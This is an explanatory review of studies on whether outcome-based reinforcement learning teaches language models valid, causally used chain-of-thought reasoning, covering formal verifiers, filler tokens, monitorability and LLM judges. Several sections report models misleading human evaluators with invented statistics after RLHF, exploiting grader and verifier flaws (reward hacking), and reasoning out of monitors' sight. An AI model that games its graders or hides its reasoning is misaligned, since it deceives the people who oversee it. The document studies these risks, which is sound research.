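Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, compared an outcome reward with one that also required valid steps. They used ProverQA, a set of computer-generated logic problems. Each problem is a short story containing facts, rules and irrelevant details, and the task is to decide whether a given statement follows. In one story, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and Hattie gains community respect if she does so. The statement to evaluate is that she does not gain respect.

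They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 769 problems. In the first version of the training, a response earned 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format. In the second, the model reasoned in English and then listed its steps in a fixed structure. For each step it had to give the premises it used (fewer than five), the rule it applied and the conclusion in logical notation. A program turned each step into a separate small problem, and a theorem prover checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

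A response then received a reward of 1 if the answer was right and every step passed, 0.3 if the answer was right but a step failed, and 0.1 if the answer was wrong but in the correct format. In a group of 16 responses, for example, 4 might be right with all steps verified, 8 right with a failed step, and 4 wrong. Under the outcome reward, all 12 right answers have an advantage of +0.58. Under the second reward, the 4 verified responses have an advantage of +1.68 and the 8 flawed ones −0.37, so training makes the flawed ones less likely. Early in training, when no response passes every check, a right answer with flawed steps still has a positive advantage, so the model can learn from it.

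A third version used the same reward levels but required complete proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The model rarely managed this, and earned the full reward on only about 14 per cent of the hard problems. These are the results on the hard problems and on a set of even harder ones called Extra, in per cent:

| Training | Hard, right answer | Hard, soundness rate | Extra, right answer | Extra, soundness rate |
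|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 9.0 | | |
| Outcome reward | 91.31 | 21.97 | 86.96 | 11.87 |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.29 | 33.11 | 83.15 | 10.45 |
| Step-checked reward | 92.97 | 76.07 | 91.94 | 56.10 |

The outcome reward almost doubled accuracy, but sound responses account for only 13 of the 45 percentage points gained. The other 32 points came from right answers with faulty reasoning. In one such response, the premises were that Alvaro was facing adversity and that he either stayed motivated or pursued his goals. The model concluded that he had overcome the challenge, which is a believable end to the story but doesn't follow.

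These figures also give a rough estimate of β, if every response with a wrong answer counts as invalid. Invalid responses reached the right answer about 41 per cent of the time before training and 89 per cent afterwards. By Wen and colleagues' formula, treating all the questions as one group, the average advantage of a valid response would have fallen from +1.08 to +0.31. So training with the outcome reward made the model better at reaching right answers through invalid reasoning, which weakened the incentive for valid reasoning.

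### Other explanations for the gap

The two main versions differed in more than the reward. The step-checked version asked for small, explicit steps, and its prompt gave each premise in logical notation as well as in English. The outcome prompt in the appendix gives the premises only in English, although the paper's main text says that prompt included formal premises too. Some of the difference between 22 and 76 per cent may therefore come from the format. An experiment that kept the structured steps but rewarded only the answer would better isolate the effect of the reward, but none of the three versions does this. The Lean version suggests that requiring formal output helps little when the model seldom earns the reward for valid steps, but complete proofs are also a much harder format.

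The difference in format can't explain the low soundness rate under the outcome reward alone, where 91 per cent of the answers were right and 22 per cent of the responses were sound. The soundness figure depends on the judge, a language model, GPT-OSS-120B. Chen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on ten responses from each of the two main versions. They agreed with all ten verdicts for the outcome reward and found the judge slightly too strict with the step-checked responses. Ten responses is a small sample, and a judge that was wrong a quarter of the time would still get all ten right in about 6 per cent of such checks. However, the step-checked model was trained on the theorem prover's verdicts, not the judge's, so it had no opportunity to learn which responses the judge would accept.

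The correct answer was also easy to guess. ProverQA normally has three answers, "true", "false" and "uncertain", but Chen and colleagues removed all the problems whose answer was "uncertain". The theorem predicts a weak signal when only two answers are possible. Removing those problems may also have inflated the rise in accuracy. The printed outcome prompt still offers "uncertain", so the model could improve just by learning never to choose it. The untrained model scored 46.0 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random between "true" and "false".

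Their second experiment makes guessing much harder. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and one has to work out from their statements who is which. With eight people there are 256 combinations. The models trained on puzzles with three to seven people, so the smallest and largest sizes here were new to them:

| People | Outcome reward, right answer | Outcome reward, soundness rate | Step-checked reward, right answer | Step-checked reward, soundness rate |
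|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.63 | 64.81 | 99.75 | 86.56 |
| 4 | 99.81 | 69.13 | 99.75 | 90.50 |
| 6 | 98.69 | 56.06 | 99.25 | 91.00 |
| 8 | 94.25 | 47.94 | 97.38 | 80.94 |

The outcome reward produced a much higher soundness rate here than on ProverQA, which would be expected if invalid reasoning is less likely to be rewarded when there are more possible answers. This is only weak support for the theorem, because the two sets of problems also differ in other ways. The step-checked reward was still ahead by at least 21 points at every size.

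With eight people, the responses that the judge considered unsound still had the right answer about 89 per cent of the time. A random guess would be right 0.4 per cent of the time, so these answers can't have been mostly guesses. Many of the responses probably contained largely correct work with one bad or missing step, which the judge's yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish from nonsense. The model may also have found some of the answers without relying on the steps it wrote.

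## Do the written steps produce the answer?

Whether a model's written steps are valid is a separate question from whether they produce its answer. A person can see the answer to a problem at once and write a valid proof afterwards. A language model could likewise compute an answer while it processes the question and then write steps that lead there. Even meaningless text could help a model reach the right answer, because each additional token gives it another position at which to compute. If the answer doesn't depend on the steps, that could also explain part of the gap on ProverQA, where an outcome reward led to many right answers but few sound arguments.

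### Cutting the chain short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, propose two measures. For the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut a chain of thought off after its first k tokens and make the model answer immediately. They record p_k, the probability of the answer that the model gave after the full chain. If the chain has T tokens, then

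$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how different two probabilities are. With natural logarithms, it ranges from 0, when they are equal, to 0.69, when one is 0 and the other is 1. If the final answer has a probability of 90 per cent however early the chain ends, CIR is 0. If the probability is 10 per cent during the first half of the chain and 90 per cent during the second, CIR is 0.18.

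Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) concerns what a reader could learn from the chain. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it occurs in the chain and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the second model reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because the second model may fill in missing steps. As written, the definition also gives 1 if the second model finds no answer either time.

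A proof written after the model has settled on an answer would have high sufficiency but almost no causal importance. A row of dots that helped the model compute would have causal importance but not sufficiency, because nobody could recover the answer from it. Neither measure tests validity, so the invalid argument that whales breathe air because some sea animals do could score well on both.

### Forty tasks

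Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. They chose tasks that the model already got right some of the time, and used GRPO with a reward based only on the answer.

RLVR did not consistently raise or lower causal importance or sufficiency across the 40 tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17, and causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy increased by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63 per cent of the tasks with smaller gains. Tasks that started with a high score on either measure tended to end with one, especially for sufficiency.

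In geometry, the trained model wrote out concrete intermediate results, such as the equations of lines. On matrix transformations, its accuracy improved while its chains of thought shrank to general plans that never showed the matrix changing. Llama 3.2 3B was an extreme case on futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. By the end of training, its whole chain of thought was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

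A chain can be useful even if its CIR is low. Suppose a model finds the answer in the first tenth of its chain and uses the rest to check it. If the answer's probability jumps from 10 to 90 per cent when the model finds the answer, CIR is only 0.04, although the first tenth was essential.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained new copies of the model to answer without a chain. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies did about as well as the models trained to reason, scoring 5 points higher on average. On tasks where at least one measure had stayed high, the models trained to reason were ahead by 18 points. This is the study's best evidence that some chains contributed nothing and others helped produce the answer.

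The results also varied with the model and the problems. A model with 1.5 billion weights ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, while sufficiency generally rose for one with 7 billion. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11 to 56 per cent. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) also found that RLVR can make chains reflect a model's computation more closely early in training, but that the effect depends strongly on the training data and its diversity.

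### Making the steps matter

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and collected worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. They fine-tuned Qwen on the steps of these solutions, without the final answers, and then applied RLVR as before. With no worked solutions, causal importance ended at about 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1. Two or eight solutions raised sufficiency to between 0.45 and 0.5. With 512, sufficiency reached about 0.75 and causal importance about 0.4. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent without worked solutions to between 50 and 63 per cent with the larger sets.

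For the second remedy, they added one of the measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model could earn the sufficiency reward just by copying the question into its chain, so the researchers also computed a stricter score after removing any paraphrase of the question from the chain, and that score rose as well. The additional reward did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks the original model almost never solved, since that reward contains no information about how to solve them.

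The two remedies suggest different causes. If two worked solutions are enough to change how a model reasons, the model could probably already carry out the steps but had little incentive to write them. The extra reward provides that incentive. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a related method that rewards a chain for being informative about the model's own output and needs no labelled examples. The method made chains more relevant to the final answer, but such rewards strengthen the link between steps and answers without making either correct.

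### Dots in place of steps

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a chain of thought can help even when it has no content. In its main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of items, each a few digits long, and has to decide whether there are three whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

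Researchers trained a small transformer with 34 million weights on 10 million examples. Half the examples included a chain of thought listing the sums of all the pairs, and the other half had dots in its place. On lists of 12 items, the model was 100 per cent accurate when it received dots before answering. A model trained to answer immediately reached only 66 per cent, close to chance, even after five times as many passes through the data.

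Each dot probably gives the model a place to work on one pair. In one layer, the model can collect two items at a dot and add them. In the next, it can check whether a third item completes the sum. At the final position, it then only has to find out whether any of these checks succeeded. To test whether the dots held useful results, the researchers froze all but the last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy increased with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent with 60 per cent of them.

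Learning to use the dots was difficult. Models trained only on examples with dots did no better than those that answered immediately. Adding written chains whose later steps depended on earlier results didn't help either, because a model can't use dots to carry out such steps one after another. Models learned to use the dots only when training also included written chains that split the problem into independent parts. Ordinary text rarely splits problems this way, and the commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did not benefit from dots.

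Some newer models answer more accurately when given filler text, even without special training to use it. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks tested two large open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Dots or similar filler raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on chains of simple equations from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. Filler also raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 54 to 72 per cent when it had to add a number to a remembered fact, such as Mozart's age at death. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected, because the computation at each token can draw only on that token and earlier ones.

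The researchers also read intermediate results from the model's internal states at the dots. When DeepSeek-V3 added two atomic numbers, the first appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When it got a problem wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. To test whether the answer depended on these states, the researchers copied the states at the dots from one equation problem into another. This changed the model's answer 35 per cent of the time, and in 6 per cent of cases it gave the answer to the problem the states came from. The dots were the same in both problems, so the useful information was in the internal states and not in the text.

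### Search records from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested text that, unlike dots, looks like reasoning. It resembles a careful search but belongs to a different problem. They trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Before each path, the training text recorded how A*, a standard search algorithm, had explored the maze. A program could check every line of this record.

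For a second set of models, the researchers swapped the records between mazes. Each training example then had a maze, the record of a search through some other maze, and the correct path through the first one. The table gives the percentage of new mazes for which the models found a correct path, and the percentage of those correct paths that followed an entirely valid record. Both were measured before and after training with GRPO, which rewarded only the path:

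| Mazes | Training records | Correct path | Valid record | Correct path after GRPO | Valid record after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 97.7 | 89.6 | 98.2 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 43.4 |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |

A model trained on paths alone solved only 10 per cent of the mazes without loops. The swapped records therefore helped a great deal, even though they contained no information about the maze being solved. When the researchers swapped only some of the records, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped records grew. The researchers conclude that a consistent format matters more than correct content.

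The swapped records may have worked like dots, by giving the model thousands of extra positions, but the experiment didn't examine the models' internal computations. Correct records may also have had a disadvantage, because a single mistake in a long search can mislead a model that relies on the record but not one that ignores it. If that is why the correct records did worse, those models were using their written steps, but badly. On harder mazes than those in training, the model trained on correct records found fewer paths, and the share of these that followed a valid record fell to 52 per cent.

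Combining the two percentages in each row gives the soundness rate. For the models trained on correct records, GRPO raised this rate from about 78 to 88 per cent on mazes without loops but lowered it from about 46 to 39 per cent on mazes with loops, even though accuracy on mazes with loops rose by 33 points. Rewarding the path can thus make a model less likely to follow a valid procedure that it had partly learned.

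The experiment has two limits. The mazes have at most 900 cells, so a model of fixed depth might solve most of them without a written search. The answer is also a list of moves, and the model can use each move to choose the next, so even the models with meaningless records wrote part of the solution step by step.

### Steps that barely affect the answer

Larger models write chains in ordinary language, which no simple program can check. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested instead whether changing a step changes the answer. They altered the numbers in one step slightly, had the model answer immediately after it, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If the two changes are E₁ and E₀, the step's score is

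$$\mathrm{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|E_1| + |E_0|\big)$$

The researchers call a step decorative if its true-thinking score (TTS) is at most 0.005, meaning that altering the step changes the answer's probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH problems, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron 3 Super. In some decorative steps, the model appeared to check its own work.

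These figures probably overstate how many steps are useless, because the model has to answer right after the altered step. At the third step of a 20-step calculation, for example, the model may not be able to predict the answer yet, so it gives the correct answer a probability close to zero whether the step is right or wrong. The step then counts as decorative, even if every later step depends on it.

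Zhao and colleagues also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the rest, which largely preserved its accuracy. This doesn't fully answer the objection either, because the remaining steps may contain results that the model could not have reached without the deleted ones. In a better test, they trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 300 shortened chains and let it write its own. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88 per cent while its average chain shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, so at least a third of the original text was apparently unnecessary. The paper incorrectly gives the reduction as 66 per cent.

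Training a model to write shorter chains of thought doesn't necessarily leave only the steps that matter to the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that after such training, the chains were mostly less useful for predicting a model's answers to related questions.

### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whose group carried out the maze experiments, explains what language models do in general as "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). A language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, rather than looking up a stored text exactly as a database does. What looks like a plan may therefore be pieced together from plans in the training data.

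*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same group, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 outperformed earlier models at planning, and described the change as a move from approximate retrieval to "approximate reasoning". In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati places current reasoning models between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He suggests that the chain of thought fills the model's context with text that makes a useful continuation more likely. He compares it to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

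Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, put the idea more formally. For a task T, there may be some additional text A such that

$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + A) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

Training teaches the model to write such a text for each task. The inequality doesn't require A to be a valid argument, or even readable. The authors accept that chains of thought may sometimes correspond to the model's computation, but see no reason to rely on this.

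The hypothesis fits the swapped records and the dots well. One of Kambhampati's arguments for it is weaker. He told Quanta that describing the steps is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution, but the opposite is true for some problems, such as parity, which gradient descent learns easily from written steps and hardly at all from answers alone.

The main reply comes from complexity theory. A transformer of fixed depth probably can't solve some serial problems, such as tracking the order of cards through a long list of instructions, if it answers immediately. Pfau and colleagues explain that writing dots in place of reasoning steps doesn't remove this limit if the number of dots grows only polynomially with the input. The dots are known in advance, so the model processes them all in parallel through the same few layers. When the model writes an intermediate result instead,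 the output of the last layer goes back in at the first. A model that solves such problems reliably at any length must therefore be using what it writes.

Brauer and colleagues' experiments show the same difference inside a model. When DeepSeek-V3 solved equations with dots or no additional text, the intermediate values formed in successive layers, as in a single calculation. When it wrote out the steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it, so the model seems to have worked through the problem as it wrote instead of describing a finished solution.

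Like the limit itself, the reply rests on a conjecture and may not apply to short problems. It also shows only that the text must carry information from one step to the next. A model could in principle do this with private code words, which would mislead a reader who took them at face value. William Merrill, who helped develop the theory and co-wrote the paper on the dots experiment, told Quanta that there is "no guarantee" that a chain of thought is meaningful.

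Retrieval and serial reasoning are also compatible. Suppose a model recalls how people usually continue from a line like the last one, applies this to the actual numbers, and writes down the result. Each step is approximate retrieval, but the whole chain is a calculation that depends on its intermediate results. Whether the calculation is valid depends on how well the recalled pattern fits each case. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, an open question in geometry. This is hard to explain as the retrieval of a complete solution, since none existed, but the model may have retrieved familiar steps and combined them.

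### Reasoning without visible steps

A model also needs its written steps less when it can work out more before writing anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss in nats. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, the same uncertainty as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with better reasoning without a chain of thought.

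Next-token prediction gives a reason to expect models to do some reasoning that they don't write down. A model lowers its loss if it can work out internally the steps that a published proof omits, so pretraining rewards inference that never appears in the text. An outcome reward doesn't counteract this, because it depends only on the answer.

Changes to the architecture can have a similar effect, according to OpenAI. Constantin reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its internal states through the same layers repeatedly. A fixed number of loops would only make the model deeper, so the limit on what it can compute when answering at once would still apply. If the number of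 loops could grow with the difficulty of the problem, the model could do long serial calculations without writing them down, and the argument that it must be using its text would no longer hold.

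## Can training reward valid steps rather than convincing ones?

An outcome reward doesn't depend on the steps, so developers who want valid steps need a verifier that can judge them. Any such verifier makes two kinds of error. It accepts some invalid arguments (false positives) and rejects some valid ones (false negatives). Let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ be the rates of these errors. If an accepted argument earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a valid argument earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and an invalid one earns ρ⁺. The difference is Youden's index:

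$$Y = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

The index is 1 for a verifier that never errs and 0 for one that guesses at random. *Checking the Checkers* explains that the index sets the strength of the training signal when errors are random. It plays the same role as α − β in the earlier proof about GRPO, where α and β were the chances that valid and invalid reasoning reach the right answer.

Checking final answers can be a poor test of reasoning even if every answer in the key is correct. By the end of the outcome-reward training on ProverQA, responses with invalid reasoning had the right answer about 89 per cent of the time, which gives an index of only 0.11. A verifier that often misjudges steps could still do better, unless the model learns to produce the errors that the verifier misses. Roughly, people who are short of time miss such errors most often, good language models miss them less often,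 and programs that check formal proofs hardly ever miss them.

### People short of time

RLHF trains a reward model on people's choices, so their mistakes can become part of the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to detect. The study used two models with 7 billion weights each, which is small by current standards, and both models are now old. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other wrote programs. Evaluators had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

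For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other reflected general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. These are the evaluators' error rates in per cent:

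| Task | All errors, before RLHF | All errors, after RLHF | Wrong output accepted, before | Wrong output accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved of their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the general reward model, about half the answers were correct, which implies that the evaluators' Youden's index fell from roughly 0.18 to 0.04. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote.

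In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the story model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story. GPT-4o classified more than 85 per cent of these shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no story at all, so their scores could not reflect whether an argument was faithful to it. The original paper's first author told them that the story was left out because the human judges in an earlier study had not had the whole story either.

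Chandna and colleagues repeated the training using the general reward model, complete stories, and a newer language model that wrote a chain of thought. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations.

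The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, as its critics say, but it shows what can happen when a reward contains almost no information about correctness. The model had no way to find the right answer and would have received no extra reward for it, so it could raise its reward only by being more convincing.

### Language models as judges

Experts with enough time make better judges, but they are too expensive to mark millions of training responses, so developers often use language models instead. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely such judges agree with experts on university mathematics. Five language models wrote proofs for 272 problems from ten fields. Then 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, each marking only problems from fields they had published in. A proof passed if it scored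 at least 0.9, which meant it was complete apart from minor gaps in the explanation.

The experts passed 86.4 per cent of the proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro and 76.8 per cent of those by GPT-5 Pro, and 67.7 per cent of the proofs overall. Seven language models then graded the same proofs. The table gives results for three of them, in per cent except for the last column:

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Youden's index |
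|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | 2.5 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 12.3 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | 8.7 | 0.53 |

The last column and the rejection rates for Llama and GPT can be calculated from the other figures. DeepSeek-V3 passed almost the same share of proofs as the experts, but only because many of its errors cancelled out. It accepted two in five flawed proofs and rejected one in eight sound ones.

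The judges' leniency also varied by field and was greatest in combinatorics, where many proofs require constructing a new object. Llama 4 Maverick's average score there was 0.36 higher than the experts', and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 higher. Other judges' largest gaps were smaller, such as 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5. Several models also wrote their worst proofs in combinatorics. Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs passed only 27.3 per cent of the time there, compared with 100 per cent in differential equations. In complex analysis, some judges were too strict and penalised routine steps that experts accept without explanation.

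More detailed instructions did not improve the best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave it a stricter marking scheme, the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67. Llama and Qwen tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, which has nothing to do with validity.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) were more hopeful in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* They tested six models on proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems, judging them against human grades. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, equivalent to a Youden's index of 0.53 to 0.75. The two studies may differ because of the problems,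 the prompts or the definition of a flawed proof. Naik and colleagues counted a proof as sound only if it had a perfect human grade.

Smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often than the leading ones did, by 13 percentage points on average, but rejected sound proofs about as often. Naik and colleagues describe two typical mistakes. A judge may restate a faulty argument and then approve it, or it may fill in a missing argument without noticing that the proof lacks one. One of their prompts makes use of the second habit by telling the judge to repair the proof, then mark the original as incorrect if the repair was substantial.

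A search for other such prompts produced a set of 12 that together led a small open model to find at least 135 of 140 known errors. But requiring proofs to pass every check would reject too many sound ones, so the final method uses 12 verdicts from eight different prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight verdicts are favourable. On one test set, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent. The smaller models could evidently recognise many errors that they missed when given a general instruction to grade a proof.

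These results come from fixed sets of proofs whose writers had not trained against the judges. If a model is rewarded for errors that a judge misses, those errors become much more common.

### Turning a grader into a reward

DeepSeek built such a reward for its DeepSeekMath-V2 model. Shao and colleagues first collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof and had experts score a sample of model-written proofs. They trained a language model to predict these scores. If the expert's score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier earned

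$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward also has a loophole, because a verifier can give the right score for a bad reason. For example, it might score a flawed proof 0 because of an error that isn't there. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. After they added this judgement to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

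Another copy of the model, the prover, then learned to write proofs. After each proof it also had to write an analysis of its own work and give it a score. Provided that the format was correct, its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the prover's analysis. If m is 1, the possible rewards for a proof that the verifier scores 0 or 1 are:

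| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The first two rows give the prover a reason to admit errors. Without such training, models tended to declare their own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. But if the verifier misses an error, the last two rows apply. The prover then earns 1 for calling the proof perfect and 0.76 for pointing out the error, because the reward for self-criticism depends on agreeing with the verifier.

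To keep the prover from exploiting errors the verifier missed, the researchers retrained the verifier as the prover improved. They ran many analyses of each new proof and used the meta-verifier to discard unfounded objections. A proof received a low score if enough analyses found real problems, and a score of 1 if none did. In the last two rounds, these automatic scores replaced all human labels.

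Repeated checks work well if their errors are independent. If one check finds an error 20 per cent of the time, 64 independent checks would all miss it less than once in a million times. Checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent, and even different models miss many of the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to about two independent votes. Two independent checks would both miss the error in this example 64 per cent of the time.

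The best evidence that DeepSeek's prover learned more than how to satisfy its verifier comes from outside the training loop. Human experts graded its highest-scoring proofs and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The prover used a lot of computation, including up to 64 checks of each proof. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

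In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method to train a model with only 4 billion weights. They used an existing open model, GPT-OSS-20B, as the grader instead of training one. It scored each proof from 0 to 7, following a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for that problem. A scheme might give 4 points for showing that a sequence is bounded and none for merely stating a particular claim.

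GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each proof's score, so a grader that gives every proof one point too many does no harm. The researchers therefore compared graders by how accurately they ranked and spaced different solutions to the same problem. Measured relative to each problem's average, GPT-OSS-20B's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 1.21 points with the strictest prompt and 1.56 points with a simple one.

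QED-Nano first learned from proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then trained on the grader's scores. The second stage raised its score on ProofBench from 33.3 to 44.9 per cent, but its score on IMO-ProofBench barely changed, from 39.5 to 40.0 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro graded both tests, so a gain could not come only from exploiting flaws in GPT-OSS-20B's grading. An experienced member of the team also reviewed a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking. The reviewer mostly agreed with Gemini's scores, which were sometimes slightly generous. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation with an algebraic error and many gaps. Other models often tried the same approach on that problem.

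Both projects suggest that a fallible grader can teach a model to write better proofs. They don't show that the grader would stay safe to use indefinitely, since longer training gives the prover more time to find the grader's weaknesses.

### Proofs that a program can check

A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of the room for judgement. The argument about whales, in a slightly abbreviated form, would look like this:

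```
theorem whales
  (h1 : ∀ x, Whale x → Mammal x)
  (h2 : ∀ x, Mammal x → BreathesAir x) :
  ∀ x, Whale x → BreathesAir x :=
fun x hx => h2 x (h1 x hx)
```

The lines marked h1 and h2 are the premises, and the symbol ∀ means "for every". The fourth line is the conclusion, and the last line is the proof, which takes any x and evidence hx that x is a whale. Applying h1 to hx gives evidence that x is a mammal, and applying h2 to that gives evidence that x breathes air. A small program called the kernel checks that each premise receives the kind of evidence it requires and that the result is the stated conclusion.

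Suppose the premises were instead "all whales live in the sea" and "some animals that live in the sea breathe air". The second premise supplies one air-breathing animal, but nothing in the proof can show that this animal is x. The kernel therefore rejects any attempt to use it for x, however persuasive the accompanying text is.

The kernel can't check whether the theorem matches the original question. If "some animals that live in the sea breathe air" is mistranslated as "all animals that live in the sea breathe air", the invalid argument becomes valid. If the translated premises contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five collections of Lean problems that reported 4,833 faults. Some statements were trivially true because of a translation mistake, and others were impossible to prove.

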